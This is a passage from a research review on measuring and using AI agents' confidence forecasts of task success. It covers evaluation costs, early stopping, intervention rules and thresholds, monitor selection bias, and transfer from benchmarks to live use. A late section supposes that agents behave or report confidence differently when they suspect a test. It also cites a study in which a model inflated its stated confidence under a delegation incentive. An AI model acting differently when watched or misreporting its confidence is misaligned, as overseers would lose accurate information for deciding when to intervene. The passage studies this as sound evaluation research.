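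The table below gives the cost of the sample sizes above. The rows on overconfidence assume that about half the runs succeed and that the forecasts contain little information. Detecting a 10-point gap with 80% power then takes $0.25\times(2.8/0.1)^2$, or about 200 runs, at the step being tested. The last two rows also assume that 5% of runs drop out at each step.

| What the test should detect | Runs | At $1.84 per run | At $475 per run |
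|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of 0.65 is better than chance | 125 | $230 | $59,000 |
| AUROC of 0.70 is better than 0.65, same runs | 1,060 | $1,950 | $504,000 |
| Forecasts are 10 points too high at the first step | 200 | $370 | $95,000 |
| The same gap after step 20 | 550 | $1,010 | $261,000 |
| The same gap after step 50 | 2,550 | $4,690 | $1.2 million |

A university group could afford all of these tests on ordinary benchmarks, but few of them on tasks as expensive as PaperBench. Nobody knows whether confidence scores work on the longest tasks, which are also the expensive ones.

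Comparing success rates can cost more than testing one confidence score. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes nine passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. At the June 2026 price of $760 per pass for GPT-5.5, nine passes cost about $6,800 and 36 cost about $27,400. Hugging Face estimates that running every combination on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the total cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

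Some confidence scores multiply the cost of each run. Sampling $k$ possible actions at each of $T$ steps takes $k\times T$ generations, so ten samples at each of 50 steps take 500 generations, compared with 50 for the agent alone.

Continuing runs from a saved prefix is more expensive still. When the true success probability is 0.5, an estimate from ten continuations has a standard error of 0.16. Running ten from each of five checkpoints per run, across 200 runs, takes 10,000 continuations. If each is half as long as a full run, they cost as much as 5,000 runs, or $9,200 at the leaderboard's average price. For measuring overall calibration, 5,000 fresh runs would usually be better, because they include more tasks and more independent histories. Continuations are worth the cost when the evaluator needs the chance of success from one particular point.

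### Using fewer or shorter runs

Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserves the ranking of agents, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 under different ways of splitting the data. The method predicts absolute success rates less reliably. It also doesn't work for benchmarks with too few tasks in that range, such as SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, which has only four.

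Filtering out very easy and very hard tasks reduces the number of runs needed to compare confidence scores within a task. Four attempts at a task with a 50% success rate produce three success-failure pairs on average, compared with 0.57 at 95%. But the filter also lowers the pooled AUROC of any score that tracks task difficulty, and it changes the overall success rate, so an agent that always forecasts its usual rate may look miscalibrated.

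Shi and colleagues keep every task and cut runs short instead. Their system, EarlyEval, uses two classifiers, one to detect signs of success and the other signs of failure. The classifiers learn from earlier agents' finished runs on the same benchmark, using features such as repeated actions, error messages and, where available, overlap with a reference solution. After each step, EarlyEval stops the run if either classifier's confidence is high enough, and records the predicted outcome as the result.

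Shi and colleagues tested it on more than 21,000 runs, each time on an agent that the classifiers hadn't been trained on. With a confidence threshold of 0.95 on SWE-bench Verified, it stopped 35% of runs, and 95% of its predictions for those runs were correct. This saved 26% of the steps, 33% of the input tokens and 29% of the output tokens, and changed an agent's success rate by 1.1 points on average. A threshold of 0.75 saved 63% of the steps but changed success rates by 4.1 points.

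Predictions of success were much less reliable on the other benchmarks. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, only 69% of predicted successes were correct at the recommended threshold when the agent used an unfamiliar harness, compared with 92% of predicted failures. On Toolathlon, which tests tool use, the success classifier never stopped a run at the recommended threshold. The method also needs existing labelled runs, so it can't help with a new benchmark.

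EarlyEval is suitable for comparing versions of an agent during development, as Shi and colleagues recommend, but they advise running agents to completion for published scores. EarlyEval is a poor source of labels for testing a confidence score. Its classifiers use some of the same signs that a monitor would use, so the two may make the same mistakes, which would make the monitor look more accurate than it is. Stopping runs early also removes late forecasts, and those that remain are not a random sample, because they come only from runs whose outcome the classifiers couldn't predict.

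### Reusing runs that someone has paid for

Kapoor and colleagues shared the logs of all their runs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens. Princeton University distributes the logs encrypted so that automated scraping doesn't put the benchmark answers into training data. Asking a model for forecasts on 2,000 prefixes of 50,000 tokens each takes 100 million input tokens. At the September 2025 prices that Kapoor and colleagues list, this would cost $10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $1,500 with Claude Opus 4.1.

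The logs cover several kinds of task under one system, but most agents attempted each task only once, so the logs allow few comparisons between runs of the same task. The leaderboard has also stopped adding new models. Bjarnason and colleagues also published their runs, which include ten attempts per task but cover only one benchmark and three open models. With either dataset, the forecasts would come from a model reading another model's run, unless the researcher reruns the original model on the saved text.

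Training produces labelled runs as a by-product. Hathidara's live training on ALFWorld took 120 rounds, each with four games and six attempts per game, which makes 2,880 runs. The repeated attempts at each game are useful for within-task comparisons. But the agent changes from round to round, so the runs don't all come from the same agent, and the training procedure favours games with mixed outcomes, which distorts the success rate. A forecaster trained on these runs also has to be tested on different ones, and Hathidara used separate games for the test.

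Recalibration may need only a small number of labelled runs. Lin and colleagues varied the number of HotpotQA runs used to fit the recalibration curve and the step-number baseline, with 400 random splits of the data. Each had a lower TC-ECE than the agent's raw confidence in about three quarters of the comparisons when fitted on 25 labelled runs, and in almost all of them when fitted on 200.

The extra labels didn't improve discrimination. The AUROC of the step number stayed near 0.56 at every sample size, and recalibrated confidence never ranked runs better than raw confidence. Neither result is surprising, since this kind of recalibration can't reverse a ranking and the step number can't separate runs at the same step. Labels can improve ranking when they are used to train a method that draws on more information, such as Hathidara's WebShop agent or the activation probes of Mammen and colleagues,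 but those methods needed hundreds of recorded runs.

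## Judging a confidence score by the decisions it improves

A confidence score is useful to an airline if staff treat some bookings differently because of it and those bookings turn out better. A low calibration error or a high AUROC doesn't guarantee this.

The simplest rule for acting on a forecast goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of $\lambda$. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the classifier should answer when $p\ge 1-\lambda$. Lin and colleagues describe the version for agents, which lets a run continue while its forecast of success is at least $1-\lambda$. If a failed booking costs the airline $100 and handing a booking to staff costs $20, then $\lambda=0.2$, and staff should take over when the risk of failure exceeds 20%.

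This rule treats the forecast as a true probability, so calibration matters, but only near the threshold. Forecasting 99% when the truth is 90% doesn't change the decision, because both are above the threshold, but forecasting 85% when the truth is 70% means the agent keeps a booking that should have gone to a person.

### Accepting or declining work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, put a price on forecasts. Models estimated their chance of solving short Python problems before trying them, and a fixed rule accepted every problem whose estimate exceeded a threshold. If success earns $r$ and failure costs $c$, the expected profit is positive when $p>c/(r+c)$. Let $f$ be the share of problems the model can solve, $a$ the share of solvable problems that the rule accepts, and $b$ the share of unsolvable ones. The profit per problem offered is

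$$r f a-c(1-f)b .$$

With $f=0.5$ and one dollar at stake either way, this is $(a-b)/2$. Perfect self-knowledge earns $0.50, and accepting everything earns nothing.

The threshold should then be 0.5. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that it accepted every problem and earned zero. With the best threshold, 0.97, it earned about $0.10. Poor calibration therefore cost it about $0.10, the amount a better threshold recovers. It lost the other $0.40 to poor discrimination, which changing the threshold can't fix. The same calculation distinguishes between the two forecasters in the ten-run example, A (which always reports 0.5) and B (which reports 0.9 on successes and 0.6 on failures).

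| Forecaster | Profit at threshold 0.5 | Profit at best threshold | Lost to calibration | Lost to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0.50 |
| B | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| GPT-4.1 | $0 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.40 |

The $0.10 figure is slightly inflated, because Barkan and colleagues chose the threshold on the same data. They also found that using forecasts beat accepting or rejecting everything only when the models could solve a moderate share of the problems. If a model can solve 90%, accepting everything already earns $0.80, and a threshold improves on that only if the share of unsolvable problems it rejects is more than nine times the share of solvable problems it rejects.

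In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues let the models themselves decide whether to accept each contract. Each model received nine contracts in a row, with the same one-dollar stakes, and saw the result of each contract it accepted. There were 512 such sequences. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose although its AUROC didn't. The other models whose profits rose sharply also gained mostly by accepting fewer contracts.

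Stated confidence fell much less than the acceptance rate, and every model still expected, on average, to succeed more than half the time. The models were risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence made them decline. For each model, a stated-confidence cut-off that varied with its earnings so far reproduced nearly all its decisions. Overconfidence therefore explains the poor results better than erratic choices do. The test was easier than real work in one respect because it used only problems that all the models had solved or all had failed. It also used single-step problems with hidden reasoning turned off, so it provides little evidence about forecasts made during a long run.

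### The same risk at two points in a run

Declining a contract always pays zero, but the value of intervening in a run depends on the point it has reached. For an intervention $i$ at prefix $h_t$, with $U$ the value of the final result after all costs, the *intervention advantage* is

$$A_i(h_t)=\mathbb E[U\mid \text{intervene now},h_t]-\mathbb E[U\mid \text{continue},h_t].$$

Suppose a completed booking is worth $100 to the airline. A person who takes over from the agent always completes it but costs $40, so handing over is worth $60. At one prefix the agent is about to search for flights, and if the run fails the customer leaves. At another it is about to buy a non-refundable ticket, and if the run fails the airline loses $200 on a wrong ticket.

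| | Before the search | Before the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of failure | 30% | 30% |
| Value of a failed run | $0 | −$200 |
| Expected value of continuing | $70 | $10 |
| Value of handing over now | $60 | $60 |
| Intervention advantage | **−$10** | **+$50** |

The agent should continue the search, and a person should take over before the purchase. Handing over is worthwhile above a 40% risk in the first case and above 13% in the second, so no single threshold suits both. In the first case, the airline can also wait for the search result before deciding. If the result shows whether the agent has the right date, handing over only when the date is wrong is worth $0.7\times100+0.3\times60=88$ dollars.

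An intervention can also come too late to help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how often this happens. They replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen step and then tried three actions: continuing, handing over to the simulator's expert planner, and quitting. A success was worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, with small penalties for steps and handovers. This comparison isn't possible with ordinary logs, which record the outcome of only one action.

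Zhang and colleagues' failure predictor did reasonably well on the usual measures, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. But among prefixes with a predicted risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the predicted risk didn't distinguish between the two. Recalibrating the agent's stated confidence reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the quality of the decisions unchanged. Decisions improved when they trained the same type of model on the same inputs to predict the value of handing over instead of the chance of failure. The average shortfall from the best action then fell from 0.513 to 0.094.

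They then ran 300 new tasks live, with GPT-5.4 taking over from smaller agents.

| Policy | Success | Handed over | Quit | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 24.0% | 0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 40.0% | 100% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.010 |
| Threshold on predicted failure | 37.3% | 48.0% | 26.7% | −0.146 |
| Trained on the outcomes of each action | **45.0%** | 35.0% | 28.3% | **+0.020** |

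The policy trained on outcomes had more successes with fewer handovers. The threshold policy did worse than quitting every task immediately, but if a failure counted as 0 instead of −1, the threshold policy would average 0.21 and immediate quitting would come last. The policy trained on outcomes is best under either scoring rule.

The benefit was smaller elsewhere: modest in a simulated science laboratory, very small on school mathematics, and indistinguishable from zero on HotpotQA. In the last two, the intervention was only to ask the same model to check its answer. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that check with the correct answer, the gain on school mathematics rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the weak intervention had limited it. On HotpotQA the gain rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, perhaps because predicted failure was already a better guide to the right action there.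 Trying both continuation and handover roughly doubles the work of collecting the data, although in a separate test a well-chosen quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the improvement.

### Interventions that do harm

Acting on an accurate failure predictor can make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure and had it interrupt three agents when the predicted risk exceeded 60%, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning to the agent's input. The predictor's AUROC was 0.94, though its 1,372 test examples came from only 21 tasks. On HotpotQA, the interruptions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 35–39%. The other two agents lost at most about 7 percentage points.

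Let $p$ be the failure rate without intervention, $u$ the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate changes by

$$p\,u-(1-p)\,d,$$

so intervention helps only when $p>d/(u+d)$. If it rescues 20% of failures and ruins 20% of successes, the agent has to fail more than half the time before intervening pays.

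Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the intervention. On ALFWorld, where Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time, they estimated $u$ at 12% and $d$ at 56%, which puts the break-even failure rate at 82%. Because the actual failure rate was higher, the pilot predicted a gain, and on the full 202 tasks the best version did raise success, from 5.8% to 8.6%. The estimate of $d$ is fragile, however, because the reported percentages are consistent with only 16 successful runs, nine of which the intervention spoiled.

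Even with perfect prediction of which HotpotQA runs would fail, the same intervention would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer.

### Warnings that come too late

Risk-coverage curves don't show how early a monitor stops a failing run. Suppose two monitors stop the same 40 failing runs out of 100, so their risk and coverage are identical. If an uninterrupted run lasts 50 steps and each step costs 4 cents, a monitor that stops those runs at step 5 saves $72, while one that stops them at step 45 saves $8.

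Money already spent matters when comparing monitors, but it shouldn't affect whether to continue a particular run. If success is worth $4 and nothing else is at stake, continuing from step 5 at a further cost of $1.80 is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 45%. By step 45, continuing costs only another $0.20, so the threshold falls to 5%. Even with perfect forecasts, a fixed threshold would stop too few runs at early steps or too many at late ones.

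Stopping an agent partway through a task can be worse than never starting it. If the agent has cancelled a customer's old ticket but not yet bought the new one, stopping leaves the customer without a ticket. A curve that counts every stopped run as "not accepted" doesn't distinguish this from stopping before the first step.

In their ALFWorld runs, Lin and colleagues located the first step that took the agent further from its goal. The position of that step shows how much time a good warning would have left to respond.

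| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with such an error | 201 | 258 |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the run | 20% of the run |
| Stated confidence in the action at that step | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Agent later made up the lost ground | 60% | 63% |
| Run succeeded | 10.0% | 7.8% |

The first error occurred with most of the run still ahead, but the agents' confidence gave no warning. In about six of ten runs, the remaining plan later returned to its pre-error length, yet at most one in ten succeeded. In runs without such an error, the published counts imply success rates of about 78% for Qwen and 71% for Llama.

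Lin and colleagues blame the steps that the agents spent undoing their errors. That may be part of the explanation, but hard games cause both errors and failures, and longer runs offer more chances to make an error. Only 2.9% of Qwen's runs and 5.6% of Llama's succeeded after an early error, even though early errors leave the most time to recover and should be the easiest to survive if lost steps are the main problem. Agents seemed to recover more often from late errors, though those figures come from only 18 and 11 runs. Handing the game to a stronger agent at several points after the first error would show directly how long a rescue remains possible.

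### When acting on the score hides its mistakes

Once staff stop or redirect runs because of a score, they no longer see how those runs would have ended. A fixed step budget also cuts runs short, but a monitor specifically removes the runs with low forecasts. Labelling a redirected run by its final result doesn't solve this, because if a person takes over and saves the booking, the run is labelled a success and a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

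Suppose a monitor forecasts an 80% chance of success for 800 runs and 20% for another 200, and staff stop the 200. Of the 800 that continue, 640 succeed, so the monitor appears perfectly calibrated. But 100 of the stopped runs would also have succeeded, so the 20% forecast was 30 points too low. Staff can't detect this error from the data because the stopped runs never finished.

Lin and colleagues advise evaluators to switch off the intervention while scoring the forecasts, or to correct for the selection it causes. Switching it off gives the cleanest measurement and suits simulators, where a wrong purchase harms nobody. In live use, the airline can instead let a random tenth of the flagged runs continue and count each of them ten times.

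| | Runs observed to the end | Success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs all stopped | 800 | 80% | 0 |
| 20 flagged runs released, no weighting | 820 | 79% | 0.007 |
| 20 flagged runs released, each counted ten times | 820 | 74% | 0.06 |
| Intervention switched off | 1,000 | 74% | 0.06 |

The example assumes that ten of the 20 released runs succeed. Weighting then gives the right answer, but chance affects the estimate more because each released run represents ten flagged runs. The estimated success rate of flagged runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if all 200 had continued.

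The airline should draw lots only once for each long run, before the run starts. If it drew again at every warning, a run with three warnings would have a one in 1,000 chance of continuing to the end, and would then need a weight of 1,000. Some flagged actions are also too dangerous to release at random, such as sending a customer's details to a doubtful address. Forecasts about those actions need to be tested in a simulator, because the weights can't correct for a kind of run that never continues.

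The random release also shows whether the intervention works. If 50% of the released runs succeed and people complete 90% of the flagged bookings they take over, intervening adds 40 successes per 100 flagged runs. If a booking is worth $100 and a handover costs $40, each handover gains an average of $40 and costs the same amount, so the airline would break even.

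## Whether calibration measured on benchmarks holds in deployment

An airline that picks its handover threshold on a benchmark assumes that bookings with a 70% forecast will succeed as often with real customers as they did on the benchmark. They may not, because the success rate depends on the tasks, the tools, the customers and the definition of success as well as on the agent. Suppose an agent states 70% for every booking, and completes 80% of the simple ones and 60% of the complex ones. It is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If nine in ten real bookings are complex, only 62% succeed, and the forecast is 8 percentage points too high.

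### What changes with real users

A benchmark task usually has one fixed goal, but real users can change theirs. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, distinguishes users who keep the same goal and correct details, users who make vague requests and leave decisions to the agent, and users who redirect the work midway. Among the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, one of the most common problems was that the user ended the session before the agent had delivered anything. An agent that learned from a benchmark to estimate its chance of success will not have seen this kind of failure.

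Success rates also differ widely between agents in live use. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates how often maintainers merge each agent's pull requests (proposed code changes), adjusting for repository and date. The estimates are 84.3% for Claude, 73.5% for Codex and 43% for Devin. A constant forecast of 84% would be calibrated for Claude but 41 points too high for Devin. The gap may partly reflect differences in the work users give these agents, but whatever its cause, a forecast carried over from one agent to another would be wrong.

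Benchmarks don't reliably predict which agent users will prefer. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from users of the coding agent OpenHands. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, yet users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven groups of tasks. This may be partly because ratings measure satisfaction, while benchmarks measure whether code passes tests. What counts as success for a forecast can also change in deployment, since METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

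### Correcting for a different success rate

If only the success rate has changed, a simple formula can sometimes repair the forecasts. Let $s$ be the success rate on the benchmark, $s'$ the rate in live use and $c$ a forecast that was calibrated on the benchmark. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success among runs with forecast $c$ are

$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\Pr(c\mid \text{success})}{\Pr(c\mid \text{failure})} .$$

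Suppose the last fraction is the same in live use, because successful runs receive the same spread of forecasts as before and so do failed runs. Then only the odds $s/(1-s)$ change, and the corrected forecast $c'$ satisfies

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'}=\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{s'/(1-s')}{s/(1-s)} .$$

If half the runs succeed on the benchmark and a fifth succeed in live use, the odds of success fall from 1 to 0.25. A forecast of 0.70 has odds of 2.33. Multiplying these by 0.25 gives odds of 0.58, so the corrected forecast is about 0.37.

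The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every forecast. *Agora* (2026), a system that assigns tasks to agents by auction, uses a more flexible version. It first fits a calibrator to many public benchmarks. During use, it then multiplies the calibrated log-odds by one number and adds another, and both numbers change over time.

### When the correction misleads

The correction works if failures are more frequent in live use but of the same kinds as on the benchmark. For example, customers may write dates more carelessly, so the agent misreads more of them, but a misread date leaves the same signs in the run as it did on the benchmark. The success rate can also fall for other reasons. Suppose two thirds of the benchmark bookings are simple and one third are complex. The agent forecasts a 70% chance of success for the simple ones and 10% for the complex ones, and both forecasts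 match the actual success rates, so half of all bookings succeed. The table shows three ways the success rate could fall to 20%.

| Setting | Success rate at a forecast of 70% | Success rate at a forecast of 10% | Share of runs with a forecast of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 70% | 10% | 67% |
| Live, more failures of the familiar kind | 37% | 3% | 51% |
| Live, five in six bookings are complex | 70% | 10% | 17% |
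| Live, a payment fault ruins 60% of otherwise successful bookings | 28% | 4% | 67% |

The formula turns 70% into 37% in every case. The corrected figure is right for the familiar failures and 9 points too high for the payment fault. It is 33 points too low for the change in the mix of bookings, because the original forecasts were still correct. If staff take over whenever the forecast is below 50%, the correction would make them take over simple bookings that the agent completes 70% of the time.

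The last column can be used to partly check the assumption without knowing the outcomes of live runs. On the benchmark, 93% of successes and 40% of failures received a forecast of 70%. If the assumption holds and the live success rate is $s'$, the share of live runs with that forecast is $0.93s'+0.40(1-s')$, so a share of 51% implies a success rate of 20%. When most bookings are complex, the share is only 17%, which would require a negative success rate, so the assumption must be false. But the payment fault leaves the share at 67%, which gives a success rate of 50%, as if nothing had changed. Only real outcomes would reveal that fault.

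### Moving a fitted calibrator to new tasks

Some of the most detailed evidence on moving between task sets comes from Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), calculates 48 numbers from a finished run:

- 19 describe how confidence changes, such as the average change in token probability from one step to the next and the largest drop.
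- 14 describe the first and last steps, such as their average token probability and entropy.
- 10 describe stability, such as how much token probabilities vary within a step.
- 5 describe length, such as the number of steps and of tokens per step.

A logistic regression turns these features $x$ into a forecast,

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}},$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from runs with known outcomes. One version keeps all 48 features. The other, "HTC-Reduced", penalises non-zero weights and kept between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark. The model is small because runs are expensive. On SimpleQA, with 100 to 400 training runs, it had lower and steadier errors than neural networks and decision trees.

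The eight benchmarks are SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA (factual questions), MATH500 (mathematics), GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE (difficult academic questions), and GAIA. Zhang and colleagues used 500 tasks from each benchmark except GPQA (448) and GAIA (165). A language model judged the answers and agreed with human experts on 90 to 95% of a sample.

They also applied each fitted model, unchanged, to the other seven benchmarks. The table gives HTC-Reduced's results for agents based on GPT-4.1. The "elsewhere" columns are averages over the seven other sources, calculated from the published figures.

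| Benchmark | ECE, fitted on the same benchmark | ECE, fitted elsewhere | AUROC, fitted on the same benchmark | AUROC, fitted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.068 | 0.217 | 0.752 | 0.704 |
| HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.185 | 0.729 | 0.692 |
| StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.217 | 0.665 | 0.643 |
| MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.290 | 0.816 | 0.722 |
| GPQA | 0.102 | 0.219 | 0.706 | 0.594 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.059 | 0.251 | 0.749 | 0.714 |
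| HLE | 0.031 | 0.327 | 0.644 | 0.596 |
| GAIA | 0.142 | 0.222 | 0.686 | 0.620 |
| Average | 0.073 | 0.241 | 0.718 | 0.661 |

Ranking degraded much less than calibration under transfer. AUROC kept about three quarters of its advantage over chance, while calibration error more than tripled. Only 12 of the 56 transfers had an ECE below 0.10.

Calibration sometimes transfers well between benchmarks. A model fitted on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the 0.082 of a model fitted on HotpotQA itself. Moving from MMLU-Pro to HLE left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.645, compared with 0.644 for direct fitting) but raised the ECE from 0.031 to 0.504. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in reasoning between multiple-choice and open questions. A difference in success rate is a simpler explanation, since HLE is much harder and the ranking didn't get worse. If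 that is the cause, correcting for the changed success rate might have removed much of the error.

On HLE, HTC-Reduced cut ECE from 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence to nearly zero, but raised AUROC by only 0.03, from 0.614. A constant forecast equal to the success rate would also have had an ECE near zero, but it wasn't among the baselines. The comparison with temperature scaling, a standard correction, is unfair on a benchmark this hard. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, which can move a forecast of 90% towards 50% but never below it. This probably explains why its ECE on HLE stayed above 0.43.

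On SimpleQA, where both problems are less severe, HTC-Reduced had an AUROC of 0.752 and a Brier score of 0.140, compared with 0.655 and 0.196 for stated confidence. When Mammen and colleagues fitted HTC to their short coding tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.800.

### One calibrator for everything

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a "General Agent Calibrator" to seven of the benchmarks together and tested it on GAIA.

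| Forecast on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability at the last step | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| HTC-Reduced, fitted on GAIA | 0.142 | **0.233** | **0.686** |
| General calibrator, all features | 0.128 | 0.250 | 0.636 |
| General calibrator, reduced | **0.118** | 0.245 | 0.647 |

The general calibrator had the lowest ECE without having seen any GAIA runs, and Zhang and colleagues propose it as a reliability layer for agents in general. On Brier score, however, the version with all features did no better than a constant forecast of 50%, and the reduced version did only slightly better. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.08 on 165 runs, so the differences in ECE between the HTC models are small by comparison.

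Combining benchmarks also makes HTC look better at telling successful runs from failed ones than it is. On the 3,446 runs from all seven benchmarks, the model with all 48 features had an AUROC of 0.843, higher than on any single benchmark. A model with only the five length features reached 0.783. A model can get such results by distinguishing runs that look like HLE, where most attempts fail, from runs that look like MATH500, where most succeed. That would not help in a deployment where the tasks are all of one kind, such as an airline agent that only handles flight requests.

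These experiments change the tasks but keep the agent, the tools and the judge the same, and nearly every task ends in a short answer with a known solution. They provide little evidence about calibration when users change their minds, actions can't be undone or tools change over time. Zhang and colleagues report gains with six models and two harnesses, but their results don't show how well a calibrator fitted to one model works on another. In its present form, HTC also needs a complete run and its token probabilities, so it can't give live warnings or work with models that don't expose those probabilities.

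### New environments and smaller models

An agent trained to give calibrated forecasts may still base them on its old success rate when it moves to a new environment. On ALFWorld, where only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, Hathidara's training lowered the agent's average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that kept its confidence this low could be far too pessimistic about easy booking tasks. Hathidara describes a test on TextWorld as a transfer, but trained the agent again in that environment, so the result doesn't show whether the forecasts learned on ALFWorld would have stayed calibrated.

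A similar problem arises in *distillation*, where developers train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a forecaster is calibrated on the larger model's runs. Lin and colleagues define the gap on the smaller model's runs as

$$\Delta=\sup_{c}\Bigl|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{small}}(Y=1\mid \text{forecast}=c)-c\Bigr| ,$$

which is the largest calibration error at any forecast value. They give two reasons to expect a gap. Small differences in behaviour add up over a long run, so the smaller model ends up in situations the larger one rarely met. It is also less likely to succeed from the same situation, which makes the old forecasts too high.

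Training the smaller model on its own runs might reduce the gap, but Lin and colleagues found no study among their 120 papers that had measured it. Researchers could get a rough measurement fairly easily by running the smaller model on a few hundred tasks with known outcomes and scoring the old forecaster on them. They could estimate the average gap this way more accurately than the worst-case gap in the formula, because some forecast values would occur only a few times.

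### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects a test. If it works more carefully than usual, it will succeed more often in the test than in live use, and forecasts fitted to the test results will be too high in live use. They will also be too high if the agent states its confidence more cautiously in the test than elsewhere. Barkan and colleagues told their agents that they were evaluating the accuracy of the forecasts, but an airline using an agent for bookings would have no reason to tell it this.

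*The Confidence Game* (2026) shows how much context can affect stated confidence. A model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and gave its confidence, first when asked directly and then in a game about delegating work, which gave it an incentive to adjust its report. When asked directly, it averaged 82.2% confidence and 72.6% accuracy. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 points, and the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 to 13.9 points. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 86.8% of the time when the model was asked directly and 74.0% of the time in the game.

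The game provides only indirect evidence about test awareness, because changing the model's incentives is different from changing whether it suspects a test. A more direct experiment would take the same saved prefixes, add or remove signs of a test such as a visible grading script, and compare the forecasts. Researchers would have to let the runs continue to the end to find out whether suspicion also changes the success rate.

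### What is known from real users' tasks

A short search in December 2026 found no study from 2025 or 2026 that checked the calibration of an agent's forecasts of success on real users' tasks. The closest figure comes from a vendor. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) announced that its coding agent would rate its confidence as green, yellow or red at the start of a session, after making a plan and when answering questions about the code. Sessions rated green were twice as likely to end in a merged pull request as those rated red.

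A merge rate twice as high for green-rated tasks as for red-rated ones shows that the ratings have some ability to rank tasks, but it can't show whether they are calibrated, because a colour isn't a probability. The ranking could be fair or weak, depending on the merge rates themselves. If half the ratings were green and half red, merge rates of 80% and 40% would give an AUROC of 0.71, while rates of 20% and 10% would give 0.60. The rating also changes how Devin works, because it asks questions when the rating isn't green and waits for approval when it is unsure of its plan.

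In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed 17 professional developers for three weeks as they worked on their own tasks. A helper agent suggested what each developer probably wanted, and the developers fully or partly accepted 86% of its 174 suggestions. This shows that the developers found the suggestions useful, but it doesn't show whether an agent could predict if a whole task would succeed.

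### Getting outcomes from live runs

Maintainers eventually merge or reject coding agents' pull requests, which provides a natural outcome for testing the agents' confidence. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), a logistic regression predicted with an AUROC of 0.960 which agent-written pull requests maintainers would merge. The model did not use the agents' own confidence, which would be worth collecting only if it improved on such a baseline. A live test must also record that confidence before any feedback arrives. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) follows the same rule by restricting its predictors to information available when the pull request opens.

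Some outcomes take longer to arrive than others, so *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) counts open pull requests separately from merged and closed ones. Suppose maintainers will eventually merge 60 of 100 requests, but in the first week they merge 45 and reject only 10. The success rate among decided requests is then 82%, and a correct forecast of 60% looks 22 points too low. Evaluators can avoid this by using forecasts of an event with a deadline, such as "merged within 30 days", and scoring only requests that are at least 30 days old. Support tickets that customers can reopen need a similar waiting period, because an apparent success may later become a failure.

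A merge is also weaker evidence if nobody reviewed the code closely. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests and excluded 1,249 that had no human comments. Evaluators have to estimate how often merge labels are wrong, as they do with benchmark checkers.

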